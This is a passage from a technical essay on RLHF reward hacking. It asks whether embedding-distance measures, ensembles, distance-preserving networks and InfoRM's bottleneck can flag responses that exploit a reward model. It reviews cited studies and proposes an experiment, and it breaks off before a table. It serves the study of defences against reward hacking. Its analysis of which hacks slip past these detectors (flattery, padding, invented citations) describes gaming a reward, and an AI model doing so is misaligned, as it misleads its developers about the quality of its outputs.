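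Conflicting labels are another source of error near the data. Suppose half the labellers prefer a detailed answer to a brief one 95% of the time, and the other half prefer the brief one just as often. The pooled preference is 50%, so the reward model learns a reward gap of 0 between the two answers. That gap is about 3 points wrong for every labeller, and collecting more labels does not correct it.

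*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) shows roughly how often people disagree. Its agreement rate counts a three-to-nothing vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. For examples about length the rate was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, even with ties and full splits removed. For examples about vagueness it was 85.7%, so about 57% were unanimous.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels, from epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. In comparisons of summaries, they found that aleatoric uncertainty varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. Embedding distance estimates only epistemic uncertainty.

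Some errors near the data have neither of these causes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies against ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. On dialogues, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. The reward models agreed in favouring lists even though the labels showed no overall preference for them: about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists.

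*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among judges gives no information about an error they all share. Similarly, a developer who checks each response's distance could easily miss a change in how often responses contain lists, because a single answer with a list is familiar and only the proportion of lists is unusual. Comparing the share of lists in a batch with the share in the preference data would reveal the change.

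### Correct scores far from the data

How often the topological answer gets a fair score depends on how well reward models generalise. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a language model's output in another. For summarisation, they tested all 30 pairings of a training language with a different target language, drawn from six languages, using best-of-n sampling. A large language model judge preferred the improved summaries to the SFT model's 58.8% of the time on average. Human judges assessed fewer language pairs and, in the best case, preferred the improved output more than 70% of the time.

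A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that each reward model learns quirks of its language, such as giving higher scores to certain words, which a policy in that language can exploit. A policy writing in another language would rarely produce those words, so the mismatch would make the reward harder to hack. Their supporting evidence is weak, because a linear formula based only on which words appeared explained nearly as much of the variation in scores across languages (63%) as within a language (65%).

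These results show that a reward model's scores can remain useful on unfamiliar text. Wu and colleagues did not measure embedding distance, so their results don't show whether it would have given a false alarm. It might not have, because a multilingual network may place a sentence close to its translation.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that fine-tuning on easy data closed 70% to 100% of the performance gap on hard questions between an untuned model and one fine-tuned on hard data. The models answered questions rather than scoring responses, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

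### Pessimism's Paradox

*Pessimism's Paradox*, which measured both distance and ensemble disagreement, is the most direct challenge to distance as a warning sign. It trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, changing only β between them. It then trained each copy further on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and compared the rewards with the accuracy of the answers.

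For the distance, the study averaged a reward model's second-to-last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each response. It took the centroid, or mean, of such embeddings for a sample of UltraFeedback training examples and computed

cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle between the embedding and the centroid)

The "hacking damage" in the table adds up how far the reward ran ahead of the true accuracy during the further training.

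| β | Cosine distance | Ensemble disagreement | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

As β rose, the responses moved closer to the training data, while disagreement and damage increased. The paper reports rank correlations of −1 and +1 for these trends, each calculated from three values of β. Three numbers can occur in six orders, two of which are strictly rising or falling, so chance produces a perfect rank correlation one time in three. But the paper gives p-values below 0.05, which three points cannot support. It lists the small number of β values and the single model family among its limitations.

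The change in distance is also small. Cosine distances of 0.175 and 0.163 correspond to angles of 34.4 and 33.2 degrees. According to the paper's algorithm listing, the experiment measured distance after DPO but before the further training, while the disagreement figures summarise the further training. The two measurements therefore describe different responses, so the study cannot show that any one response was both close to the data and uncertain.

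The damage figures have a flaw that may favour the lowest β. The study divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and counts negative differences as zero. For the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million. A number of that size would result if the policy solved no problems in its first batch and about a third of them later. Any such steps would count as no damage.

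The proposed mechanism fits the measurements poorly. The paper argues that a high β compresses the policy into a narrow range of outputs, but the entropy of the three policies was nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in its appendix ends with the result that entropy does not fall as β rises, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The paper also concludes that high β pushes responses out of the reward model's training distribution, although the distances it measured went down.

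Distance from a single centroid is not a fair test of distance measures in general. The data may form several clusters, and there is no baseline for how far UltraFeedback responses typically lie from their own centroid. If they typically lie at 0.17, all three policies were ordinary, and if they typically lie at 0.05, all three were far away. Cosine distance also ignores how much the data spread in each direction, which Mahalanobis distance and the confidence width take into account. The centroid also came from a small sample, equal in size to the square root of the number of training examples, so 50,000 examples would give a sample of only 224.

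Ensemble disagreement is an imperfect standard for judging embedding distance. Using a synthetic labeller with known preference probabilities, Gleave and Irving found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error. When distance and disagreement conflict, as they did in *Pessimism's Paradox*, either could be misleading. *Pessimism's Paradox* used GSM8K, which has known answers, so it could have checked whether the more distant responses were the ones with wrong rewards.

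### What a flag is worth

Hacked responses may be rare, and then even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 responses are hacked. A distance threshold flags 90% of the hacked responses and 10% of the good ones. That makes 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so the share of correct flags is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.14 = 32%

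If only 1% of the responses were hacked, about 8% of the flags would be correct. If half were hacked, 90% would be.

A 32% success rate is useful for choosing what people should check. Reviewers would read 140 responses instead of 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 hacked ones. A penalty built into the reward is different because nobody checks it. It lowers the scores of 95 good responses along with the 45 hacked ones. Let g be the average loss from discouraging a good response and h the average gain from discouraging a hacked one. The penalty is worth having only if

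45h > 95g, or h > 2.1g

When hacked responses are nonsense, h is large and the condition is easy to meet. It may be harder to meet when they are only slightly padded answers. The good responses with large distances are also the unusual ones, so a policy trained with the penalty could lose most of its unusual good answers.

A stricter threshold helps. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* flags a response when its Mahalanobis distance is so large that less than 1% of SFT responses would exceed it, assuming normally distributed embeddings. If that threshold flagged 1% of good responses and still caught 90% of hacked ones, 83% of the flags in the example would be correct. But the 1% applies to SFT responses, and a trained policy's good responses may differ from SFT responses because training improved them.

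The paper reports that ordinary responses from trained policies stayed close to the SFT responses in its bottleneck space, a pattern it did not find in standard reward models. GPT-4 identified hacked responses by looking for common patterns of reward hacking, so it could have counted unfamiliar or mild hacks as ordinary.

The same paper also tested a penalty on distance. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 rated the penalised policy's answer better 28.2% of the time and the unpenalised policy's better 24.2% of the time; the rest were ties. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 39.2% and 16.3%. The penalty was therefore worth using on harmlessness prompts but made little difference on helpfulness prompts, where there is probably more room for an unusual good answer.

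### Whether optimisation pushes errors outwards

Defenders of distance measures can reply that the 5% base rate is the wrong number to use. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* argues that a useful guarantee has to cover the response that gets selected, and a strong optimiser selects extreme ones. If errors are larger far from the data, most of the highest scores will belong to distant responses that the reward model greatly overrates.

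A simple example shows when this works. The true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for all responses. Nine in ten responses are near the reference set, and the reward model's error on them has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest are far away, and the error on them has a standard deviation of 2. The true reward and the error are normally distributed and independent. In a second version, one response in twenty is a flattering answer that lies near the reference set and gets 3 extra points from the reward model. The table gives each group's share of the responses that score above a threshold.

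| Score above | Far, no flattery bias | Far, with flattery bias | Flattering and near, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 96% | 28% | 71% |
| 6 | over 99% | 67% | 33% |

Without the bias, defenders of this view are right. Distant responses make up 10% of the positive scores but 96% of the scores above 4. A distant response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of only 0.8, compared with 3.2 for a near response.

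With the bias, most responses that score above 4 are flattering answers close to the data. About one response in 76 scores that high, so best-of-n sampling with n around 76 would mostly select flattery. Above a score of about 5 or 6, most responses are far from the data, but only one response in 1,800 scores above 6. So the reply holds for very strong optimisation, but moderate optimisation exploits the labellers' biases first. This order depends on the size of the bias and on how fast errors grow with distance, which nobody seems to have measured for a real reward model.

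Experiments give the defenders some support. In a small simulated environment, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that the data barely constrained the learned reward outside the training distribution, and that neural networks produced falsely high rewards there. New agents trained on these rewards could fail, but averaging five reward networks removed the failures. With language models, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that ordinary PPO and a version that penalised ensemble disagreement both pushed responses towards the maximum length the model could generate during training.

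In their study of ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues also saw summaries double in length, well beyond the length of those in the preference data. They note that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way, and they recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the preference data. This supports using distance measures, but their policies also overused lists, which were common enough in the preference data that a distance measure might not flag them.

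A longer response may not have a large Mahalanobis distance. If embeddings with d coordinates are normally distributed, the squared distance of a familiar response has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), which is about 91 for 4,096 coordinates. If an otherwise typical response lies 10 standard deviations out along a direction that tracks length, its squared distance rises by about 100. That is little more than one standard deviation of the squared distance, and roughly one familiar response in seven would be farther away. Length also varies widely in preference data, so doubling it might be a shift of only two or three standard deviations, which adds less than 10. With 128 coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 16, so a shift of 10 standard deviations would stand out, but a shift of three would not.

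## Whether reward training keeps the differences that a distance needs

In the length example above, a longer response moves the embedding only if the network still encodes length. If the network maps an unfamiliar response to the same embedding as a familiar one, the distance between them is zero. This is called feature collapse, and it is why dogs were embedded like cats in Li and colleagues' test. For reward models, the question is how much feature collapse their training causes.

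### How training merges different inputs

In a small demonstration in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost onto a single line, and it mapped a point far from both clusters onto one of them.

Deep kernel learning trains a network together with a Gaussian process that takes the network's features as input. The training loss includes the term log |K + σ²I|, where K holds the similarities between training features and σ² is the noise variance. For two training points with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − k². Its logarithm is 0.19 if the features are far apart (k = 0) and −1.56 if they coincide (k = 1). The network can therefore lower this part of the loss by moving features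 together.

The Bradley-Terry loss has no such term. If p is the predicted probability of the human choice and φ the weights of the reward head, the gradients of the loss are

- for the chosen embedding: −(1 − p) φ
- for the rejected embedding: +(1 − p) φ

The loss pushes the two embeddings in each pair apart only along φ. It neither protects nor directly erases their differences in other directions, but those differences still change because all embeddings come from the same network weights. Reward models also start from a language model's features and train briefly. Zhang and colleagues used at most three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.000005. Reward training therefore probably causes less collapse than deep kernel learning, although a reward model can also inherit merged features from its base model.

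Reward training can shrink the differences along a direction without removing them, and Mahalanobis distance still detects them because it divides by the spread. Suppose the reference responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001 in some direction, and a hacked response lies at 0.01. Its Mahalanobis distance along that direction is 10, the same as if the values were 1 and 10. A ridge can make the confidence width much less sensitive to this difference. With 10,000 training embeddings, the width along that direction is 0.1 without a ridge and 0.01 with a ridge of 1. No rescaling can recover the difference if training merges the responses, for example by moving the hacked response to 0.001, among the reference responses.

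### Errors in the encoder

The encoder is everything below the reward head. Suppose it gives the same embedding to an answer with a real citation, which deserves a score of 2, and an answer with an invented citation, which deserves −3. Any reward computed from that embedding is wrong by at least 2.5 for one of them. If the model gives both a 2, the second score is wrong by 5, but the two answers have the same Mahalanobis distance, confidence width and nearest-neighbour distance. Labelling more answers with real citations makes the answer with the invented citation look even more familiar.

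In general, let m(e) be the average true reward of the responses that share the embedding e. Then

r* − r̂ = (r* − m(e)) + (m(e) − r̂)

The first part is the encoder's error and the second is the head's error. A distance computed from e can indicate the size of the head's error, but it is the same for all responses that share e, so it cannot distinguish those with a large encoder error from the rest.

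The remainder in Zhang and colleagues' proof is an error of the first kind. Written out, the true reward is

r*(x, y) = e(x, y) · φ* + φ₀ · ∇e(x, y; w₀) · (w* − w₀)

Here φ₀ and w₀ are the starting weights of the head and the encoder, w* are the encoder weights that would give the true reward, and ∇e is the derivative of the starting embedding with respect to the encoder's weights. The last term depends on the response, but the theorem's constant does not. If the term were 0.1 for ordinary responses and 4 for one hacked response, the constant would have to be at least 4, and the bound would not show which response had the large term. AdvPO has the same limitation. Its search for unfavourable rewards changes only the head's weights, so two responses with the same embedding get the same pessimistic reward.

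Zhang and colleagues defend their focus on the head with two results from other work. In one, researchers froze a network and retrained only its last layer on a small dataset without a misleading correlation, which made the network much more robust. In the other, a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels from a weaker model still classified well once it had a head fitted to correct labels. Both results suggest that useful information often survives in the last hidden layer, and the second case resembles reward modelling. But the researchers chose which distinctions to test and had labels for them, whereas a policy may produce responses that differ from familiar ones in ways those tests did not cover.

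The real citation and the invented one both score 2, so the policy gains no reward by switching from the real one to the invented one. It may still write the invented one more often because inventing a citation is easier. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the SFT model. If the SFT model was 50 times as likely to invent a citation as to find a real one, the trained policy is too, and training raises both probabilities by the same factor. Encoder errors therefore do harm when the bad version of a well-rewarded response is easier to produce than the good version.

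### Networks that preserve distances

One remedy is to constrain the encoder. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. They give two conditions for this. The output layer must measure distance in the embedding space, and the encoder h must preserve distances between inputs approximately:

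L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit rules out collapse. The upper limit stops trivial changes to the input from moving the embedding far.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1, the block's outputs for two inputs are between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times as far apart as the inputs were. To keep α small, at every training step SNGP estimates each weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, SNGP scales the matrix down. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

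The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the limits multiply. With 32 blocks and α = 0.1, a difference may shrink to 3% of its size or grow 21-fold. With α = 0.5, it may shrink by a factor of 4 billion, and once α reaches 1, nothing limits how far it can shrink. In practice the limit is often looser. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set it to 3 in a similar model, DUE, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also note that the downsampling layers in their image network do not preserve distances. In transformers, attention weights change with the input, so limiting the weight matrices does not by itself limit how much a block can change a difference.

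Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe two alternatives. Their earlier method, DUQ, penalizes gradients with respect to the input that are larger or smaller than a fixed size. This is easy to implement, but its effect depends on the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues add that in a residual network the penalty can push g towards zero, so that the block just copies its input. The second alternative is a reversible network, whose inputs can be recomputed from its outputs. Reversible networks can guarantee the property but need much more memory and can be hard to train. A developer could also keep a constrained encoder and fit a Mahalanobis distance to its features, which would avoid training a Gaussian process.

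#### What the tests found

These experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and mostly used small image classifiers. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to sort users' requests into 150 services, then tested whether its uncertainty identified requests that belonged to none of them. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where 1 is perfect. The last column instead gives the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted versions of familiar CIFAR-10 images, so lower is better.

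| Network | BERT, out-of-scope requests | CIFAR-10, street-view numbers | CIFAR-10, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.757 | 0.781 | 0.153 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.733 | 0.974 | 0.178 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.831 | 0.976 | 0.175 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.880 | 0.990 | 0.090 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.862 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

On BERT, replacing the output layer without constraining the encoder gave 60% of SNGP's improvement, so the features of an ordinary fine-tuned language model still contained much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar requests. Constraining the encoder helped further, but only with the new output layer. On corrupted images, each change alone made the confidence less accurate, while both together made it nearly as accurate as the ensemble's. The ensemble still classified more of those images correctly, 77.9% compared with 74.6%.

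Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a larger contrast for deep kernel learning. One unconstrained model scored 0.498 at separating CIFAR-10 images from street-view numbers, which is no better than chance, and a constrained one scored 0.959. Part of this contrast may come from the network architecture, which differed between the two models. An ordinary network with the constrained model's architecture scored 0.932 using only the uncertainty of its class predictions.

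Preserving distances in the encoder is not enough for reliable uncertainty estimates if the output layer is too simple. SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a linear model on a finite number of features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed on a one-dimensional problem that SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between the data was wide with 1,000 training points but as narrow as on the data with a million. The confidence width also comes from a linear model on finitely many features, so with enough varied preference data it can become small even in regions that contain no data.

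Smoothness can also conflict with what a reward model has to do. "This dose is safe" and "this dose is not safe" differ by one word, but their true rewards may be far apart. A tight upper limit on how far the embedding can move between them would make that gap hard to learn. Semantic distance would be a better standard than distance between word vectors. Liu and colleagues say the preserved distance should be semantically meaningful, but the constraint applies to the vectors passing through the network.

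*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an extended study of SNGP, treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important signals. A classifier has a decision boundary for every input, so both distances are available. A reward model has a boundary only when it compares two responses, at the point where each is equally likely to win, so a single response has a distance from the training data but none from a boundary.

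### An ordinary last layer or a bottleneck

Spectral normalisation tries to keep differences between inputs, whereas a bottleneck reward model tries to remove most of them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calls its model InfoRM. A head on the language model turns each response into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of a small latent vector. Training draws the vector at random from that normal distribution, and a small network computes the reward from it. The objective is

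maximise: log-probability of the human choice − β × KL(latent distribution, standard normal)

where the second term covers both responses in the pair and β sets the strength of the compression. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy.) For one coordinate, the KL term is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The KL penalty on a coordinate is zero if the coordinate ignores the response (μ = 0, σ = 1) and 3.8 if it carries a clear signal (for example, μ = 2, σ = 0.1). With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, that signal has to improve the log-probability of the human choices by about 0.38 to be worth keeping. The model therefore merges responses that differ only in ways the labels did not depend on, which is an intended form of feature collapse.

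Zhang and colleagues rely on the last layer of an ordinary reward model, whereas the InfoRM paper claims that hacked responses reliably appear as outliers only in InfoRM's latent space.

Compression can make outliers easier to detect by removing coordinates that vary for irrelevant reasons, as in the comparison of 4,096 and 128 coordinates above. InfoRM's compression doesn't seem to have discarded anything the standard benchmarks require, since InfoRM matched ordinary reward models on test data like its training data and scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher on RewardBench across four base models.

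The direct evidence for the stronger claim, that ordinary reward models lack this property, is weaker. In two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the ordinary model's space, outliers were scattered and often were not hacked responses. But t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours while distorting the distances between groups, so a plot cannot show how a Mahalanobis distance would perform in the original space. Even in InfoRM's space, the results depended on the choice of distance. Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses, but under Euclidean distance they overlapped heavily with the others, and cosine distance was near zero for nearly everything. The detection pipeline also maps the latent vectors in a way that makes hacked responses stand out more, and a fair comparison would apply the same mapping to the ordinary model.

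Some of the plots place responses from a policy trained against an ordinary reward model in InfoRM's latent space. That policy had learned to exploit the ordinary model, so these plots show InfoRM detecting another model's errors rather than its own. Training a policy against InfoRM would push it toward responses that exploit InfoRM's own errors, including those of its encoder.

#### Which hacks each would miss

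Length shows how the two effects of compression interact. The paper says that InfoRM filters out length, and policies trained with it did write substantially shorter answers. But it also counts verbose or repetitive text among the hacks that appear as outliers. A long answer could not stand out for its length if the latent vector contained no information about length, so either some of that information remains or these answers stand out for another reason, such as repetition. If the latent vector does ignore length, the reward ignores it too, and padding an answer no longer raises its score. The danger is that a discarded feature also cannot lower the score when it should.

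The table applies this reasoning to four hacked or faulty answers. Its entries are predictions, not results.

| Answer | Distance in an ordinary last layer | Distance in the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its conclusion ten times, after labellers favoured thorough answers | Larger, but other coordinates may drown it out | Large, if the latent vector kept thoroughness |
| Contains 200 emoji, which were equally common in chosen and rejected answers | Large, if the last layer still records emoji | Small, because the labels did not depend on them |
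| Cites an invented study that the encoder represents as a real one | Small | Small |
| Praises a faulty proof, as many chosen answers did | Small | Small |

The first row favours InfoRM and the second favours Zhang and colleagues. The bottleneck model gives the emoji no reward, so training would not push the policy towards them, but neither the reward nor the distance would discourage a policy that started using them anyway. Both methods fail in the last two rows, in the third because of the encoder and in the fourth because of the labels.

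These predictions apply to features that vary in the training data. The compression term acts only on training responses, so it does not determine where a completely new kind of text is embedded. In either representation, an answer in a language absent from the preference data might be close to familiar answers or far from them.

### An experiment to decide between them

Zhang and colleagues' set-up with a gold reward model is a good starting point for an experiment. One would train an ordinary reward model and a bottleneck model from the same base model, on the same gold-labelled pairs, and then train a policy against each without a KL penalty. As a control, one would also reduce the ordinary model's last layer to the same number of coordinates as the bottleneck, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. If the control did as well as the bottleneck,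 the benefit would come from having fewer coordinates and not from what the bottleneck learned to keep.

Every response from both policies should then get a Mahalanobis distance in each of the three representations, computed with the same reference set, covariance estimator and additional mapping, if any. Using both policies shows whether a representation detects attacks on its own reward model or only attacks on the other one. Because reward, distance and error all tend to rise during training, the test should compare responses that come from the same training step and have similar rewards. Within each group, the best representation is the one whose distances rank the responses' errors most accurately. The two models' scores should be put on the same scale and, since their zeros are arbitrary, the error should be measured relative to an SFT response to the same prompt.

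To separate the head's error from the encoder's, a second measurement would freeze each encoder, fit a new linear head to the gold scores of half the prompts' responses, and test it on the other half. Suppose the original reward model's squared error averages 4. If the new head lowers it to 0.5, the embedding contained nearly all the information needed and the old head caused most of the error, as Zhang and colleagues assume. If the error only falls to 3.5, no linear head can remove most of it. A small nonlinear network should then be tested the same way, because the embedding may hold the information in a form that a linear head cannot use. If the network also fails, even with more data, distances computed from that embedding are unlikely to find those errors.

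This requires several times as much data as one batch of 64 responses from each point where Zhang and colleagues logged their run. Those batches would total 9,600 responses, and half of them would be too few to fit 4,096 weights reliably.

A researcher could test the predictions in the table by copying good answers and adding one defect to each copy, such as an invented citation, repeated conclusions or 200 emoji. People should confirm that each change makes the answer worse, because the gold model may also miss some defects. For each type of change, the test would measure how far the embedding moves relative to its normal spread and how much the reward changes. A change that lowers the true quality but moves neither the embedding nor the reward is an encoder error. Running the same pairs through the base language model would show whether reward training merged the two versions or they already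 had nearly the same embedding.

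## Which responses and which layer to measure from

Before computing a distance, a developer has to choose which responses to measure from and which layer's vectors to use. Both choices can change the result, because a response can be close to the preference data but far from anything the SFT model writes, and it can look ordinary in one layer of a network but strange in another.

### Preference data or SFT responses

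Distance from the preference data estimates whether the reward model has trained on anything similar, which the argument for the confidence width depends on. Distance from the SFT responses measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, as the KL penalty does. The two distances roughly agree if labellers compared the SFT model's own responses, but the responses they compared often came from elsewhere.

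In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, for example, the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. The paper measures distance from SFT responses, so an answer typical of the SFT model gets a small distance even if the comparisons contained nothing like it. Conversely, if the preference data include many answers from a stronger model and the policy learns to write like them, the distance from the SFT responses grows even though the reward model may score the new answers accurately.

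Embedding distance and KL also respond to different changes. If the policy learns to open every answer with a phrase that the SFT model used once in 100 answers, the KL penalty with β at 0.1 is 0.46 points of reward. The phrase may barely change the embedding, so a distance penalty would be close to zero.

The paper's comparison of the two penalties is consistent with this. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the policy with the distance penalty on 51% to 62% of helpfulness prompts and the policy with the KL penalty on 13% to 17%. On harmlessness prompts the margin was much smaller, at 30% to 33% against 24% to 28%. But with Llama 2, the distance penalty hardly beat no penalty on helpfulness, so most of its advantage over the KL penalty there probably came from avoiding the KL penalty's restrictions.

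The paper also discards responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid before its outlier test, to make the data closer to a normal distribution. If the SFT model occasionally writes a legitimate but unusual kind of answer, this filter can remove those answers from the reference set, and the test can then mistake later answers of the same kind for hacks.

The preference data are the better reference for judging whether a reward is reliable. SFT responses are easier to get, because anyone with the SFT model can generate them, while developers who publish a reward model don't always publish the preference data it was trained on. Yu and colleagues used a language model's own responses for this reason.

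### Chosen responses, rejected responses and sample size

The reward model learns from rejected responses as well as chosen ones. Suppose chosen responses are centred on 1 along some direction and rejected ones on −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new response at −2 is typical of the rejected group, so the reward model can reasonably score it low. It is 3 standard deviations from the mean of the chosen responses, but only 1.4 from the mean of both groups combined. A reference set of only chosen responses would therefore flag a bad answer that the reward model already handles correctly, because the distance would reflect quality as well as familiarity.

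In practice the two groups may lie much closer together. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a linear probe on a frozen language model's hidden states picked the preferred reply in Anthropic's dialogues only 61.5% of the time. If the probe's scores are normally distributed and independent within each pair, this accuracy puts the groups' centres about 0.4 standard deviations apart. A reward model with 76% accuracy would separate them by about 1. Either gap is a small shift along one direction out of thousands, so which group to measure from should matter little in a full last layer. It could matter more in a bottleneck latent space, where most of the remaining coordinates help to predict preferences.

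A sample of a few thousand responses is enough for a rough picture, but it can miss rare topics. If a topic accounts for 100 of 200,000 responses, a random sample of 2,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The confidence width doesn't require sampling, because the matrix M stays the same size however many embeddings go into it, and computing all the embeddings takes one pass through the data. For methods that need a sample, drawing a minimum number of responses from each topic would reduce the risk of missing rare ones.

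### Reference sets that go stale

Embeddings from different versions of a network are not comparable. If developers retrain the whole reward model on new comparisons, they have to recompute the embeddings of the old comparisons. If they retrain only the head, the old embeddings remain valid, and they can add the new comparisons to M.

A reference set of SFT responses can also become outdated. After a few rounds of labelling, the reward model has been trained on the improved policy's responses, but they still score as outliers because they are far from the original SFT responses. Replacing the reference set with the current policy's responses creates a worse problem if nobody has labelled them, because the distances no longer show how far the policy has drifted from the reward model's training data. Suppose the policy drifts half a standard deviation in the same direction between replacements.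 After ten replacements it is five standard deviations from where it started, but its distance from the latest reference set has never exceeded 0.5. Responses should be added to the reference set only after people have labelled them and the reward model has been trained on those labels.

A policy's hidden states for the same text change during training, so distances from stored reference states become outdated. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) passed the same prompts and responses through a Llama 3 policy after 60, 120, 180 and 240 training steps, and the last-layer states differed markedly between steps. A developer measuring distance in these states would have to keep passing the reference set through the current policy. The policy in that paper wrote 512 responses per training step, so refreshing 10,000 reference responses would take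 as many passes as scoring about 20 steps' output. A frozen copy of the policy would avoid this, but its states wouldn't reflect changes in how the policy processes text.

### Odd questions that look like odd answers

Embeddings vary with the prompt, so a good answer to a question about Icelandic fishing quotas may lie far from the reference set just because no other prompt mentions fishing quotas.

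Suppose some directions of the embedding record the topic, others record how the response is written, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of a topic part and a response part. An ordinary answer to a common question might score 50 on each part, or 100 in total. A heavily padded answer to a common question might score 50 for topic and 150 for response, or 200 in total. An ordinary answer about fishing quotas might score 400 for topic and 50 for response, or 450 in total. A threshold of 300 would flag the good answer about fishing quotas and miss the padded one.

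This matters less for an alarm that covers a whole training run. If the developer tracks the average squared distance on a fixed set of prompts, the topics stay the same, and any change must come from the responses. Some training algorithms, such as the RLOO algorithm Huang and colleagues used, also remove part of the effect. RLOO subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If the penalty is the squared distance, the part due to the topic is the same for all responses to that prompt, so it cancels.

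If the penalty is the distance itself, as in the InfoRM paper, the topic part does not cancel. Padding a common answer raises the distance by 4.1, from √100 to √200. Padding the answer about fishing quotas raises it by only 2.2, from √450 to √550. The penalty for padding is therefore about half as large on the unfamiliar topic, where it is likely to be needed more.

One remedy is to compare each response with others to the same prompt. The developer draws m responses from the SFT model, averages their embeddings to get ē(x), and computes

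distance(x, y)² = (e(x, y) − ē(x))ᵀ W⁻¹ (e(x, y) − ē(x))

where W is the covariance of responses around their own prompt's average. The topic part then drops out, which leaves 50 for the good answer about fishing quotas and 150 for the padded one. Zhu and colleagues' covariance of differences rests on the same idea. An average of eight responses is itself noisy, which raises the expected squared distance of every ordinary response by one eighth.

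The method uses one W for all prompts, although answers to "write a poem" vary far more than answers to "what is the capital of France", so good poems will tend to have large distances. It also does not detect unfamiliar prompts, although the reward model may well rank answers about an unfamiliar topic, such as fishing quotas, less reliably than answers about a familiar one, such as cooking.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

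Another remedy subtracts a second distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed it for classifiers, to detect inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. Their score for an embedding z is

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Here MD is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, and MD₀ is the squared distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data. Up to a constant, the score is twice the logarithm of the ratio of z's density under that single distribution to its density under the nearest class.

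The subtraction removes much of the random variation that uninformative directions add to the squared distance. In their image test, unfamiliar inputs stood out along the 120 directions of greatest variance and looked ordinary along the rest. Suppose 1,000 directions vary identically within a class and across the whole dataset. They add random variation with a standard deviation of about 45 to the plain distance and none to the relative one. For an input 5 units from both the class mean and the overall mean, a further direction with variance 1 within the class and 25 overall would add 25 to the plain distance and 25 − 1 = 24 to the relative one. The increase is easy to detect only in the relative distance, because the random variation hides it in the plain one.

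The table gives the probability, as a percentage, that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance.

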